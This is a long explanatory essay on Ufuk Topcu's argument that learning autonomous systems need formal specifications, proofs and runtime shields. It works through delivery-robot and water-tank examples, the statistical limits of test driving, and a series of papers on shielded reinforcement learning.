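# Ufuk Topcu's views on formal guarantees for learned systems

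## What does Topcu argue, and why is testing not enough for him?

Ufuk Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. He directs the university's Center for Autonomy, which studies drones, robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act without continuous human control. He grew up in Turkey, earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2008, worked at Caltech until 2012 and then at the University of Pennsylvania, and moved to Texas in 2015. He argues that a system that learns needs an explicit statement of what it must do, a mathematical argument that it will do so, and a way to enforce safety while it runs. He sees a role for testing but does not think it is enough on its own.

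The mathematics comes from formal methods, techniques for stating what a system must do and for proving that a model of it does so.

### The basic terms

Take a delivery robot that carries parcels across a campus and has to cross one road. A *specification* is a precise statement of the behaviour its makers require, together with what they assume about anything the robot cannot control. Suppose they require that the robot is never on the road while a car is near, and that it eventually reaches the door. The rule about cars is a safety property: something bad never happens, and any violation shows up in finite time. The rule about the door is a liveness property, and no finite wait can disprove it, since the robot might still arrive. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such requirements. With □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the specification reads:

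□¬(on the road ∧ car near) ∧ ◇(at the door)

A *model* is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, and the proofs are about this description. The simplest kind lists a finite number of situations (robot at the kerb, on the road, at the door; car near or absent) and the possible moves between them. A real robot's position varies continuously, so this finite model is an abstraction, and it must account for everything that can happen on the real street that affects safety. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a monograph that Topcu co-wrote, describes models as representations of "our knowledge—and the limitations in it".

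*Verification* checks whether all behaviours of the model satisfy the specification. For a controller that crosses at fixed intervals, the check fails and produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the robot rolls off the kerb just as a car arrives. *Synthesis* computes a controller that satisfies the specification by construction, or shows that none exists. None exists for the campus road if the model includes no assumptions about traffic, because cars could then keep coming forever. One does exist if we assume that the road will always clear again, however long the robot waits, and that a road that is clear when the robot sets off stays clear until it is across. This controller waits at the kerb until the road is clear and then crosses. Anyone who deploys the robot can also see which assumptions its safety depends on.

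Drivers are less predictable than that. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Suppose a car turns into the road during one crossing in a thousand. "Never" must then become a limit on a probability, and the period matters because over a thousand crossings the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

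*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A robot that learns this way doesn't need to know any probabilities in advance. But if it is rewarded for fast delivery and has never met a car on the road, its experience gives it no reason to pause before crossing, and it may learn to pause only after a collision.

### From guarantees for learners to continuing assurance

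Topcu addressed this problem in his early statements. In *Learning with specifications*, the abstract of a talk he gave at Caltech on 23 May 2017, he wrote that existing learning algorithms often lack the verifiable guarantees "necessary for autonomous systems". He presented three algorithms that offer guarantees during and after training. One combined probabilistic specifications with a theory of how much data a learner needs. Another added a component that overrides the learner only when a safety violation is about to become inevitable, which is the idea behind a shield. The third learned from demonstrations with the help of side information written as temporal-logic formulas.

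A week later, Topcu explained why autonomous vehicles need learning, even though it is hard to vouch for. "We can't pre-program everything about an autonomous vehicle," he said in *Robot Control* (2017), an interview feature from the Oden Institute, the computational engineering institute in Texas where he is on the core faculty. He added that the vehicle will sometimes have to respond on the fly. When people pointed to Google's self-driving cars as a great accomplishment, he answered that the Wright brothers' first flights had been the beginning of understanding aerospace engineering. The comparison implies that although the cars could drive, the theory of why they drive safely, and when they will stop doing so, was still to come.

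Topcu has made the same argument in his talks since at least October 2017. In USC's *Autonomous systems in the intersection of learning theory, formal methods and controls* (2017), he wrote that the boundaries between disciplines delay, and may even obstruct, progress, and that autonomous systems need "hybrid solutions" drawn from learning, formal methods and control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves through feedback. He repeated this almost word for word in a 2022 conference keynote, HSCC's *Autonomous systems in the intersection of formal methods, learning, and controls*, and in the University of Houston's *Autonomous systems in the intersection of control, learning, and formal methods* (2025).

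The examples changed, though. In the USC abstract, they were controllers correct by construction and learning algorithms with guarantees. In the HSCC abstract, they were physics-informed neural networks, which have known laws of motion built in, and a method for inferring what a task is while learning to perform it. For the delivery robot, this would mean programming in the mechanics of wheels and letting the network learn how tyres grip wet paving. Topcu said such methods improve data efficiency "by several orders of magnitude" and perform better in unfamiliar environments. These claims are about performance, and a robot that learns from a thousandth of the data can still drive in front of a car. The word "guarantee" appears in neither the 2022 nor the 2025 abstract. This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since the 2023 monograph is entirely about guarantees, and building in physics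 also reduces the uncertainty a proof must cover.

In 2026 he focused on what happens after a system goes into service. "Autonomous systems are designed to operate in environments we cannot fully predict," he said in a university news release, *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026). He told The Daily Texan, the student newspaper, that current certification is like a final exam, in which a system is approved if it passes a "fixed checklist" of challenges. In the Oden Institute's *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026), he asked what people currently know about a system's behaviour, under what conditions and with what confidence. His remedy, which he calls dynamic certification, is to repeatedly revise the uses and contexts in which a system may operate. He had wanted guarantees about an algorithm in 2017, but by 2026 he was asking for assurance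 about a particular system in particular conditions at a particular time.

### The case against relying on tests

The monograph's introduction gives the fullest account of why testing falls short. Topcu is the last of the monograph's nine authors, and the passage partly follows an earlier text by the first author, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn of Iowa State University. Topcu therefore put his name to this argument but did not formulate it alone.

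Topcu's argument begins with where faults come from. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that engineers may understand every subsystem of a vehicle and still fail to foresee how the subsystems will behave together. In their example, a trajectory planner draws the path the car is to follow. A steering controller limits how quickly the wheels may turn at low speed, to protect the steering hardware. A safety system brakes hard when the car has strayed too far from its path and come too close to an obstacle. All three are sound and easy to build in isolation.

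Now the car has to make a tight turn from low speed while merging into traffic, with a concrete barrier beside the road. The steering limit keeps the wheels from turning fast enough to follow the sharp bend in the planner's path, so the car runs wide, towards the barrier, and the safety system brakes. But the limit is stricter at lower speeds, so braking leaves the car even less able to make the turn, and when it moves off it runs wide again. It ends up stuck in the middle of an intersection, repeatedly starting and braking. An earlier analysis by Wongpiromsarn and others traced the failure to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the geometry of the planner's paths, and found no inherent flaw in the software design. The design lacked a condition connecting its parts, namely that no path may bend more sharply than the steering can manage at the speed the car will be going.

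A fault like this needs low speed, a sharp bend and a nearby obstacle at the same time. If any of these is missing, the car drives normally, so a tester can watch it for a long time without seeing the fault. This happened with Alice, an autonomous Ford that Caltech entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles (Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2013). Its defect stayed hidden through more than 300 miles of test driving and first appeared in the competition. That is very little testing by present standards, and a defect that shows up on average once in a thousand miles has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300. Alice is good evidence that interaction faults survive ordinary testing, but only weak evidence that a large modern fleet would miss them too.

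The argument against relying on more test driving is that there are too many situations to cover. Streets are unstructured, they change abruptly, and they may contain people who mean harm; Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write of an "unreasonably large number" of test scenarios. For example, forty yes-or-no features of a street scene (rain, roadworks, a cyclist on the left) already give more than a trillion combinations. Changing one component can also create new faults with the others, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Fixes also add complexity. A simple program for choosing manoeuvres may have fewer than five states, but after engineers have dealt with the corner cases found in testing, it may consist of three interacting machines with more than 20 states each. Together these have over 8,000 joint states, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call the result "almost impossible to analyze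 or debug".

Topcu and his co-authors conclude that testing and simulation are not enough to ensure that a design has no bugs. A passed test covers one case, whereas verification covers every behaviour that the model of the car allows, though the proof holds only for the model, not the car itself.

Formal methods can also reveal problems in the requirements before anyone has built a car. One Singapore driving handbook advises leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow lane with a badly parked vehicle, a car cannot pass and obey both rules. Synthesis would show that no controller can satisfy both, whereas a road test would show only that the car behaves oddly.

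### What a clean record can prove

Still, a company does not have to test every one of the trillion combinations to show that crashes are rare. Ordinary driving samples situations roughly as often as they occur, so passengers will seldom meet a combination that never came up in a very long test.

It would take about 300 million failure-free miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one per 100 million miles. This calculation is an illustration, not Topcu's. It assumes that failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, so the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). At a rate of one failure per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5% when *n* = ln 20 / λ, which is about 300 million miles. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a record that clean would be less than 5%.

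*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, makes the same argument. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that it would take 275 million miles to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They thought the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances. Fleets have grown since, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in Austin, so the objection about time is much weaker.

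The calculation assumes, however, that software and conditions stay the same throughout. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, a reliability researcher described this best case as "invariance of everything". A system that keeps learning does not meet this assumption. A fleet that covers a million miles a day would need 300 days without a software change to collect its evidence, and after an update the old miles are evidence about a different controller. They keep some value if someone can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, but that requires reasoning about how the software works, which mileage cannot provide. Conditions change as well, since a learner that drives differently gets into different situations. Proofs have the same problem, as a proof about last month's controller does not cover this month's, but engineers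 can at least attempt a new proof without another 300 million miles.

Many machines will never be used enough for statistical testing. According to Levy, the Texas project on dynamic certification uses shipboard firefighting and underwater mine countermeasures as its trial domains. No navy will have hundreds of millions of fires from which to collect statistics.

Topcu objects to relying on a one-time test against a fixed list, not to testing itself. The reliability researcher on the mailing list preferred to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, and Topcu's programme takes the same approach. The university's text, as Levy gives it, describes certification informed by "modeling, testing, and evolving human judgments". Topcu told The Daily Texan that a normal day on the project mixes mathematical theory with experiments that reflect real-world conditions.

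A March 2026 article in The Daily Texan quotes Topcu as writing that the "core safety challenges have remained consistent", and he named uncertainty, adaptation and interaction with complex environments. David Fridovich-Keil, an assistant professor in Topcu's department who also leads a group in the Center for Autonomy, told the newspaper that autonomous safety, at least for cars, is "for all intents and purposes … solved", and pointed to how far the technology had come in ten years.

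Local incident counts do not settle the matter, because the sources don't give the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate. The Daily Texan gives 51 reported incidents involving Waymo cars in Austin since June 2025, six of them with minor injuries, and Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026) gives at least 14 crashes for Tesla's robotaxis. An Austin fire captain offered stronger support for Topcu's side when he told Axios that first responders have repeatedly flagged cars that fail to recognise hand signals or the stop arms of school buses. Those are the "rare, ambiguous and previously unseen situations" that Topcu described to the same outlet, and a good average can hide failures in them.

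Fridovich-Keil's claim is easiest to defend if it is limited to results on roads the cars have already driven. Regulators cannot use it to judge whether the cars will be as safe with next month's software or in the next city, and he is much less confident about those questions. "Dynamic certification is hard," he said, and he thinks it is still an open question what is even possible.

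## How can a system that learns be guaranteed safe?

A learning system keeps changing its own controller, so a proof about the controller can be out of date before it is finished. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) avoid this problem without proving anything about the learner alone. They add a component called a shield, which a program computes in advance, and prove that the learner and shield together obey the safety rules, however little the learner has learned. Topcu is the last of the paper's six authors, who aim to "let, whenever it is fine, a learning agent do whatever it is doing" and to interfere only when safety requires it.

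The idea came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect circuits that are too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The full controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but only a few rules are critical. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a phase before green switches from one road to the other. Their tool computed a shield for these rules in a fraction of a second. The shield corrects the controller's output only when a rule requires it, and it works with any controller, even one whose code the buyer cannot see. An inspector could therefore certify the shield without having to certify the controller.

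This earlier shield relied on violations being rare. If a second violation occurred while the shield was still recovering from the first, it still enforced the rules but no longer limited how far its output differed from the controller's. That suits a nearly correct circuit better than a learner that explores by trial and error. A car also needs time to stop, while a traffic light can turn red at once. The 2017 construction therefore adds a description of how the learner's surroundings can change.

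### Building the shield

A program first translates the safety rules, written as a temporal-logic formula, into a *safety automaton*, a machine with finitely many states. At each step, the automaton reads the action taken and a label containing the facts that matter for safety (such as "car near"), then moves to its next state. Some states are safe, and a run obeys the rules exactly when the automaton never leaves them. The states also act as a memory, which is necessary for a rule like "a valve that opens stays open for three seconds" because it can't be checked by looking at a single moment.

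Engineers also have to supply the abstraction of the surroundings, as another automaton over the same labels and actions. It specifies which sequences of labels and actions are possible, but not their probabilities, and it can be small because it leaves out anything irrelevant to safety.

The program then combines the two automata into a game between the controller and the environment. A position in the game is a pair consisting of a state of the safety automaton and a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment chooses the next label, the controller answers with an action, and both automata move. The controller loses if the safety automaton leaves its safe states. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the controller wins by default, since it only has to cope with environments that fit the abstraction. With *Q* and *F* for the states and safe states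 of the safety automaton, and *Q*ₘ and *F*ₘ for those of the abstraction, the safe positions are

(*F* × *Q*ₘ) ∪ (*Q* × (*Q*ₘ ∖ *F*ₘ)).

From some safe positions, the controller can no longer guarantee that it will stay safe. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The program therefore computes the *winning region* *W*, the set of positions from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with the set of unsafe positions, adds every position from which the environment can force the play into that set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The remaining positions form *W*. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a later review in *Communications of the ACM*, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game.

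The shield then allows action *a* in position *g*, after label *l*, if and only if the next position δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) lies in *W*.

### Why the proofs work

*Correctness* means that every run which learner, shield and environment can produce together obeys the safety rules, and that the shield always leaves at least one action open. The game must start in *W*, because otherwise no controller could guarantee safety and no shield exists. *W* is defined so that from any position in it, whatever the environment does next, at least one action keeps the game in *W*. The shield allows only such actions, so the game stays in *W* forever. A violation can occur only after the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so the guarantee holds even for a large neural network that is half trained or badly trained.

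A shield that kept the delivery robot at the kerb forever would also be correct. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also require *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation. In his 2017 Caltech abstract, Topcu explained that this restraint is meant to preserve the learning algorithm's other desirable properties.

The proof of minimum interference uses an imaginary environment in which everything the abstraction allows has positive probability. If the shield blocks an action, this environment can force a violation after that action using only moves the abstraction allows. Violating a safety property takes finitely many steps, and each step here has positive probability, so the whole violation does too. The action is therefore risky in the imaginary environment whatever the learner does afterwards. Nothing in the abstraction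 or in the events so far rules out that this is the real environment, so the shield had to block the action.

The interference is therefore minimal only for a given abstraction, and with a cruder one, the shield blocks more actions that would have been harmless. An abstraction that is wrong, not just crude, is a more serious problem. The guarantee also covers only the "never" part of a specification. The shield keeps the delivery robot off the road while a car is near, but the learner still has to get the robot to the door. According to the review, a shield can at least keep a system out of states from which it could no longer reach its goal, such as a drone's battery being empty.

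### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The heater's energy use depends in an unknown way on how full the tank is, and the learner has to find an efficient way to run it. Water flows in only when the valve is open, at between 1 and 2 litres per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

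The safety automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and for how long (one second, two seconds, or three or more). The abstraction has 100 states, one for each whole litre. Combining the two gives 600 states. Adding one state for all violations and one for all behaviour that the abstraction excludes gives a game of 602 states.

If the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 litres. The automaton accepts levels from 1 to 99:

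93 + 3 × 2 = 99, but 94 + 3 × 2 = 100.

The shield therefore doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres. If the valve closes, it has to stay closed for three seconds, and in the worst case the tank loses a litre each second:

4 − 3 × 1 = 1, but 3 − 3 × 1 = 0.

So the valve may not close below 4 litres.

A position in the game has to include both the level and the state of the valve, because the safe choice depends on both. At 95 litres, a closed valve must not open, but one that has already been open for three seconds may stay open for another second, because the level can reach at most 97 litres in that time and the valve is then free to close.

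The example also shows that a coarse abstraction can make a shield more restrictive than safety requires. A tank with 3.5 litres would still hold at least half a litre after three seconds with the valve closed. But the abstraction treats every level from 3 up to 4 litres alike, so the shield keeps the valve open.

### Before or after the learner

A shield can be placed before the learner or after it. If it comes before, it lists the safe actions at every step, and the learner makes the final choice among them. In effect, the learner is given a different environment where the unsafe actions don't exist. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, though. According to the review, common methods such as deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, have versions that can.

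If the shield is placed after the learner, the learner can pick any action, and the shield replaces the unsafe ones. This is easier to add to an existing system. It works even with a learner that has finished training, and the learner needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to train the learner when the shield replaces its action. The learner can receive a penalty for the action it chose, which discourages it from choosing that action again but doesn't guarantee that it never will. Or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned, but then the unsafe action looks just as good as the safe one, and the learner may well keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely.

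In both cases the learner may still choose unsafe actions when training ends, so a shield placed after it has to stay on. Removing a shield placed before the learner would also be risky, because the learner could then choose actions it has never tried.

The learner can make replacements less disruptive by submitting a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one. This also lets the learner learn about several actions in a single step.

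Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shielded learner can still converge on the best behaviour the shield allows. The environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges here if two conditions hold. First, the learner must in general see the state of the shield as well as that of the environment, because at 95 litres the effect of choosing "open" depends on how long the valve has been open. Second, if none of the learner's ranked actions is safe, the shield must choose the replacement with probabilities that don't change over time. Many deep-learning methods have no general proof of convergence even without a shield, so this result is of little use for them, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on convergence.

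### The 2017 demonstration

Alshiekh and colleagues tried the method in four kinds of simulation, including two grid worlds, on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Safety rules | Time to compute the shield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits coloured regions in order, 9×9 grid with four bombs | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Shielded robot stayed safe and tended to learn faster |
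| The same kind of task, 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path |
| Car drives clockwise around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | Unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; shielded car never crashed and learned faster |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | Not given | Same performance as without a shield, and no violations |
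| Water tank | As above | Under 1 second | Both learners reached the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

In the 9×9 grid, they also tested a robot that had no shield but was heavily punished for unsafe actions. It broke the rules during training and never reached the highest reward.

The theorem implies that there will be no violations, so their absence mainly confirms that the software behaved as proved. The worlds were small, and their builders knew how they worked. In the grid worlds, the abstraction was exact. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield took the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to get such information from sensors.

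The faster learning is more informative because no theorem guaranteed it, but it isn't universal. According to the review, a shield can also slow learning, since experience of unsafe states may help a learner understand its task. In the 2018 conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues kept only the shield placed after the learner and replaced *Seaquest* with a game like *Pac-Man*. They computed the shield in under seven seconds, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first attempt onwards. Later methods can handle environments with billions of states, according to the review, and researchers have begun to apply shields to robots and self-driving cars.

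### Guarantees with probabilities

A guarantee over every run must rule out a one-in-a-billion accident as well as a likely one. If other vehicles can always behave wildly enough to cause a collision, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. The review describes shields that tolerate a small risk. They block an action if, even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold. In the review's demonstration, a drone flew between buildings in gusty wind. It learned faster and earned more reward with thresholds of 3% and 5% than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

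But the shield applies the 5% threshold separately at each step, so the risk over the whole flight can exceed 5%. The drone may take the same small risk repeatedly, and the risks add up as they did over the delivery robot's thousand crossings.

Topcu had earlier worked on a guarantee in which probability plays a different role, and he presented it alongside the shield in his Caltech talk. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) consider a robot on unfamiliar terrain. They assume the possible states and actions are known but the probabilities of each action's outcomes are not, because the robot slips more on sand than on pavement and nobody has measured how much more. The robot has to find a policy (a rule for choosing its actions) that maximizes the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification.

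Their algorithm counts how often each action leads to each state. A state becomes "known" once the robot has visited it often enough to estimate its probabilities accurately. When the algorithm plans, it treats reaching any unknown state as a success, so the robot heads for unknown states unless its current policy is already close to the best. Once every state is known, the algorithm computes the final policy *f*. Fu and Topcu prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

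|*U*ᶠ(*v*, *T*) − *U*\*(*v*)| ≤ ε for every state *v*.

Here *U*ᶠ(*v*, *T*) is the probability that *f* succeeds within *T* steps from *v*, and *U*\*(*v*) is the highest probability any policy could achieve with unlimited time. The number of steps needed for learning grows at most polynomially in the number of states and actions, *T*, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The accuracy parameter ε limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible policy, which may itself be poor. In Fu and Topcu's example with eight states, the best policy succeeds from the start with a probability of only 0.22445, so a policy can meet the guarantee and still fail about 78% of the time. The confidence parameter δ limits the probability that a training run produces a policy outside the promised accuracy. With δ = 0.05, this may happen in up to one run in twenty, and there is no sign of which runs these are.

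Neither parameter covers safety during learning. The algorithm stops only when every state is known, and states become known through repeated visits. In another example, a simulated robot patrols a 10×10 grid with four kinds of terrain and has to avoid certain cells. It took 155,089 steps to learn the best policy. If the forbidden cells count as states, the robot had to enter them many times before it finished learning. The delivery robot would have to explore the state "on the road with a car near". A shield protects the robot starting with its first step, whereas Fu and Topcu's guarantee applies to the final policy.

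Higher accuracy also takes more steps. The eight-state example took 55,321 steps with ε = 0.05 and 274,968 with ε = 0.01. In the second case, the algorithm had found the best policy after 204,468 steps and used the other 70,500 only to establish that the policy was good enough.

The number *T* may look like a technical detail, but a guarantee of this kind needs some such knowledge about the environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a learner can have it in every environment only if a fixed, finite number of steps settles whether the requirement holds. "Never enter the trap" is not such a requirement. Imagine two buttons, one of which opens a door with probability *p* each time, while the other opens a trap with the same probability. Until something opens, the learner can only guess which is which. To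 be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

attempts. For δ = 0.05 that is 2,302 attempts if *p* is one in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know *p*, no fixed number of attempts is enough. Yang and colleagues point out that *T*, which Fu and Topcu's guarantee depends on, is generally unknown as well. A shield escapes the problem because it doesn't have to discover the trap. Its abstraction must already include the trap, though it need not say how often it opens.

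Later work has tried to assume less prior knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that starts with an estimate of the smallest probability in the environment and halves it at every stage. They prove that the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards, but that stage depends on the same unknown quantities, so users can't tell when they have reached it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches with a shield built from a learned model, which keeps the learner safe with high confidence during and after training.

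## What happens to a guarantee when its assumptions fail?

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write in the monograph that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". They say the "most significant barrier" to certifying a system is making sure that the formal model agrees with the assumptions engineers made earlier in the design. A proof about the delivery robot holds for the real robot only if the model includes everything traffic can do, the sensors report the facts the model refers to, and the specification describes what people want. If one of these assumptions fails, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the real robot.

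### When the model is wrong

In the game that defines a shield, the controller wins by default once the environment does anything the abstraction excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all positions after that point into one "paradise state", where every action keeps the game in the winning region. On a real machine, after a single such departure, the shield therefore never blocks an action again, and nothing in the construction raises an alarm.

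The water tank shows how this could happen. Its abstraction assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, so the shield lets the valve open at 93 litres. Suppose the inflow really reaches 3 litres per second. The valve has to stay open for three seconds, and if nobody draws any water,

93 + 3 × 3 = 102,

which is 2 litres more than the tank holds. A shield built for the true inflow would not have let the valve open above 90 litres.

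After the first second, the level is 96 litres. The abstraction allows a rise of at most 2 litres, so it excludes this level, and the game enters the paradise state. The sensible response would be to close the valve early and accept some wear, because the tank will otherwise overflow about 1.3 seconds later. The shield now allows the valve to close early, but also allows it to stay open.

Engineers could connect an alarm to the paradise state, since the game always reaches it before any violation. In the tank example, the alarm would leave very little time to respond, and it might stay silent for months while the model was wrong. If someone is drawing a litre per second, an inflow of 3 litres raises the level by only 2, which the abstraction allows. Every reading then fits the model until the valve opens at 93 litres while nobody is using hot water.

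### Does a shield need a model?

Alshiekh and colleagues say the "main downside" of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, because without one "there is no way to know which actions are allowed".

The argument is sound for a guarantee that holds from the first action. A learner without prior knowledge could discover which action is unsafe only by having the accident, as with the two buttons, one of which opens a trap.

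The argument doesn't settle how much the designer has to know, though. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let experts supply the form of a model and leave some of its quantities open. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. When the driver commands an acceleration *u*, the train's actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, and nobody knows θ or φ in advance. The shield uses a lower bound θₗ on θ and an upper bound φᵤ on φ. If *B* is the strongest braking the driver can command, a train at speed *v* then needs a stopping distance of

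*v*² / (2(θₗ*B* − φᵤ)).

As the train measures its own acceleration, the bounds tighten and the shield lets it run closer to the stopping point. For example, at 20 metres per second and with *B* = 1 metre per second squared, bounds of 0.8 and 0.1 require 286 metres to stop, while bounds of 0.95 and 0.05 require 222. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. It also still depends on the experts being right that the relationship is linear and that the noise follows a normal distribution with a known spread.

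### Learning the model from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, describes a shield that needs even less prior knowledge, because a program learns the environment's probabilities from samples. The program computes an interval for each probability, because a shield built from the best estimates would inherit their errors. The shield protects against every combination of values within the intervals.

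The researchers prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation at or below a chosen limit *p*. Under some further conditions, at least one allowed policy also earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. In their experiments, they learned the intervals with 95% confidence, a figure separate from *p*. In up to one learned model in twenty, the intervals may not contain the true probabilities, and then the guarantee about *p* may not hold.

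They tested the method in two versions each of three simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields stayed within the limit. Shields built from best estimates often exceeded it when samples were scarce, even though their learners earned high rewards. In one version of *Pac-Man*, a small sample left the intervals so wide that the program couldn't build a robust shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. That is too few to confirm a low probability of violation, so the main evidence for safety is the proof.

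Sampling alone can't show that an event is impossible. If no car turned into the road during 1,000 crossings, a 95% interval computed by the paper's method would still allow this event a probability of up to

1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.37%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume they know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 1% and every sample has had the same outcome, 368 samples are enough to rule out any other outcome with this confidence.

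The guarantee also depends on where the samples come from. In the experiments, they came from a simulator in which the program could try every action in every state, including the disastrous ones. But a simulator is a model, and if it differs from the street, the 95% confidence applies only to the simulator. A weaker version of Alshiekh and colleagues' claim therefore still holds. Someone must know something about the dangers in advance, but it may be enough to know which events can happen, or how rare the rarest of them is.

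### When some risk is acceptable

A classical shield guarantees safety and permits every safe policy. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can always do both when the specification allows a violation with some probability between 0 and 1.

Their proof uses a small example, adapted here to the delivery robot. The robot arrives at a north or a south crossing, each with probability ½, and can either wait for a gap or drive straight out, which always causes a collision. The specification allows a collision probability of up to 50%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. A robot that drives straight out at only one of the crossings meets the specification, while one that does so at both always crashes. When the robot is about to drive straight out at the north crossing, the shield has no information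 about what it would have done at the south one. Blocking the robot may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but a shield that lets it drive straight out at both crossings isn't safe.

Designers therefore have to choose between guaranteeing safety and allowing every safe policy. Heck and colleagues show that a common older design, which evaluates each action separately, doesn't guarantee safety, because small risks can add up as they can for the drone. They propose an "optimistic" shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in cases where its behavior hasn't been observed. This shield allows every safe policy but also some unsafe ones. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the unobserved cases. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield allows.

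What they call a saturated shield falls between these. It is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one such shield permits recklessness only at the north crossing and another only at the south. They have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they can approach one by adding recorded decisions one at a time and checking after each addition that the shield is still safe. The shield keeps its guarantee if it grows between episodes, but it can let an unsafe policy through if it grows after every step.

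The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the dilemma by requiring the learner to divide its risk budget among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur, so the shield doesn't have to guess. The learner starts with a budget of *p*. In the example, it could assign a collision probability of 1 to the north crossing and 0 to the south, which averages 50%. All these guarantees still depend on the model, and Heck and colleagues assume that its probabilities are known exactly.

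### When the system can't see what matters

The *Seaquest* shield read the facts it needed from the simulator, but a delivery robot has only its sensors. If a parked van blocks their view, the robot can't detect whether a car is near, and a shield that requires this information can't function.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), with Topcu as last author, give the shield a list of all the states the system could be in. After each action, a program finds every state the action could have led to from any state on the list, then removes those that couldn't have produced the new observation, all without using probabilities. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the robot observes next, a safe policy still exists for the resulting list. Behind the van, the list includes both "car near" and "no car near", so the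 robot has to move to where it can see before it may cross.

The list depends on a partial model. If the task is only to avoid bad states, the model must contain every transition that can happen, and may contain extra ones. If the shield must also keep the goal within reach, the model must contain all the real transitions and no others, because an imaginary one could look like a route to the goal.

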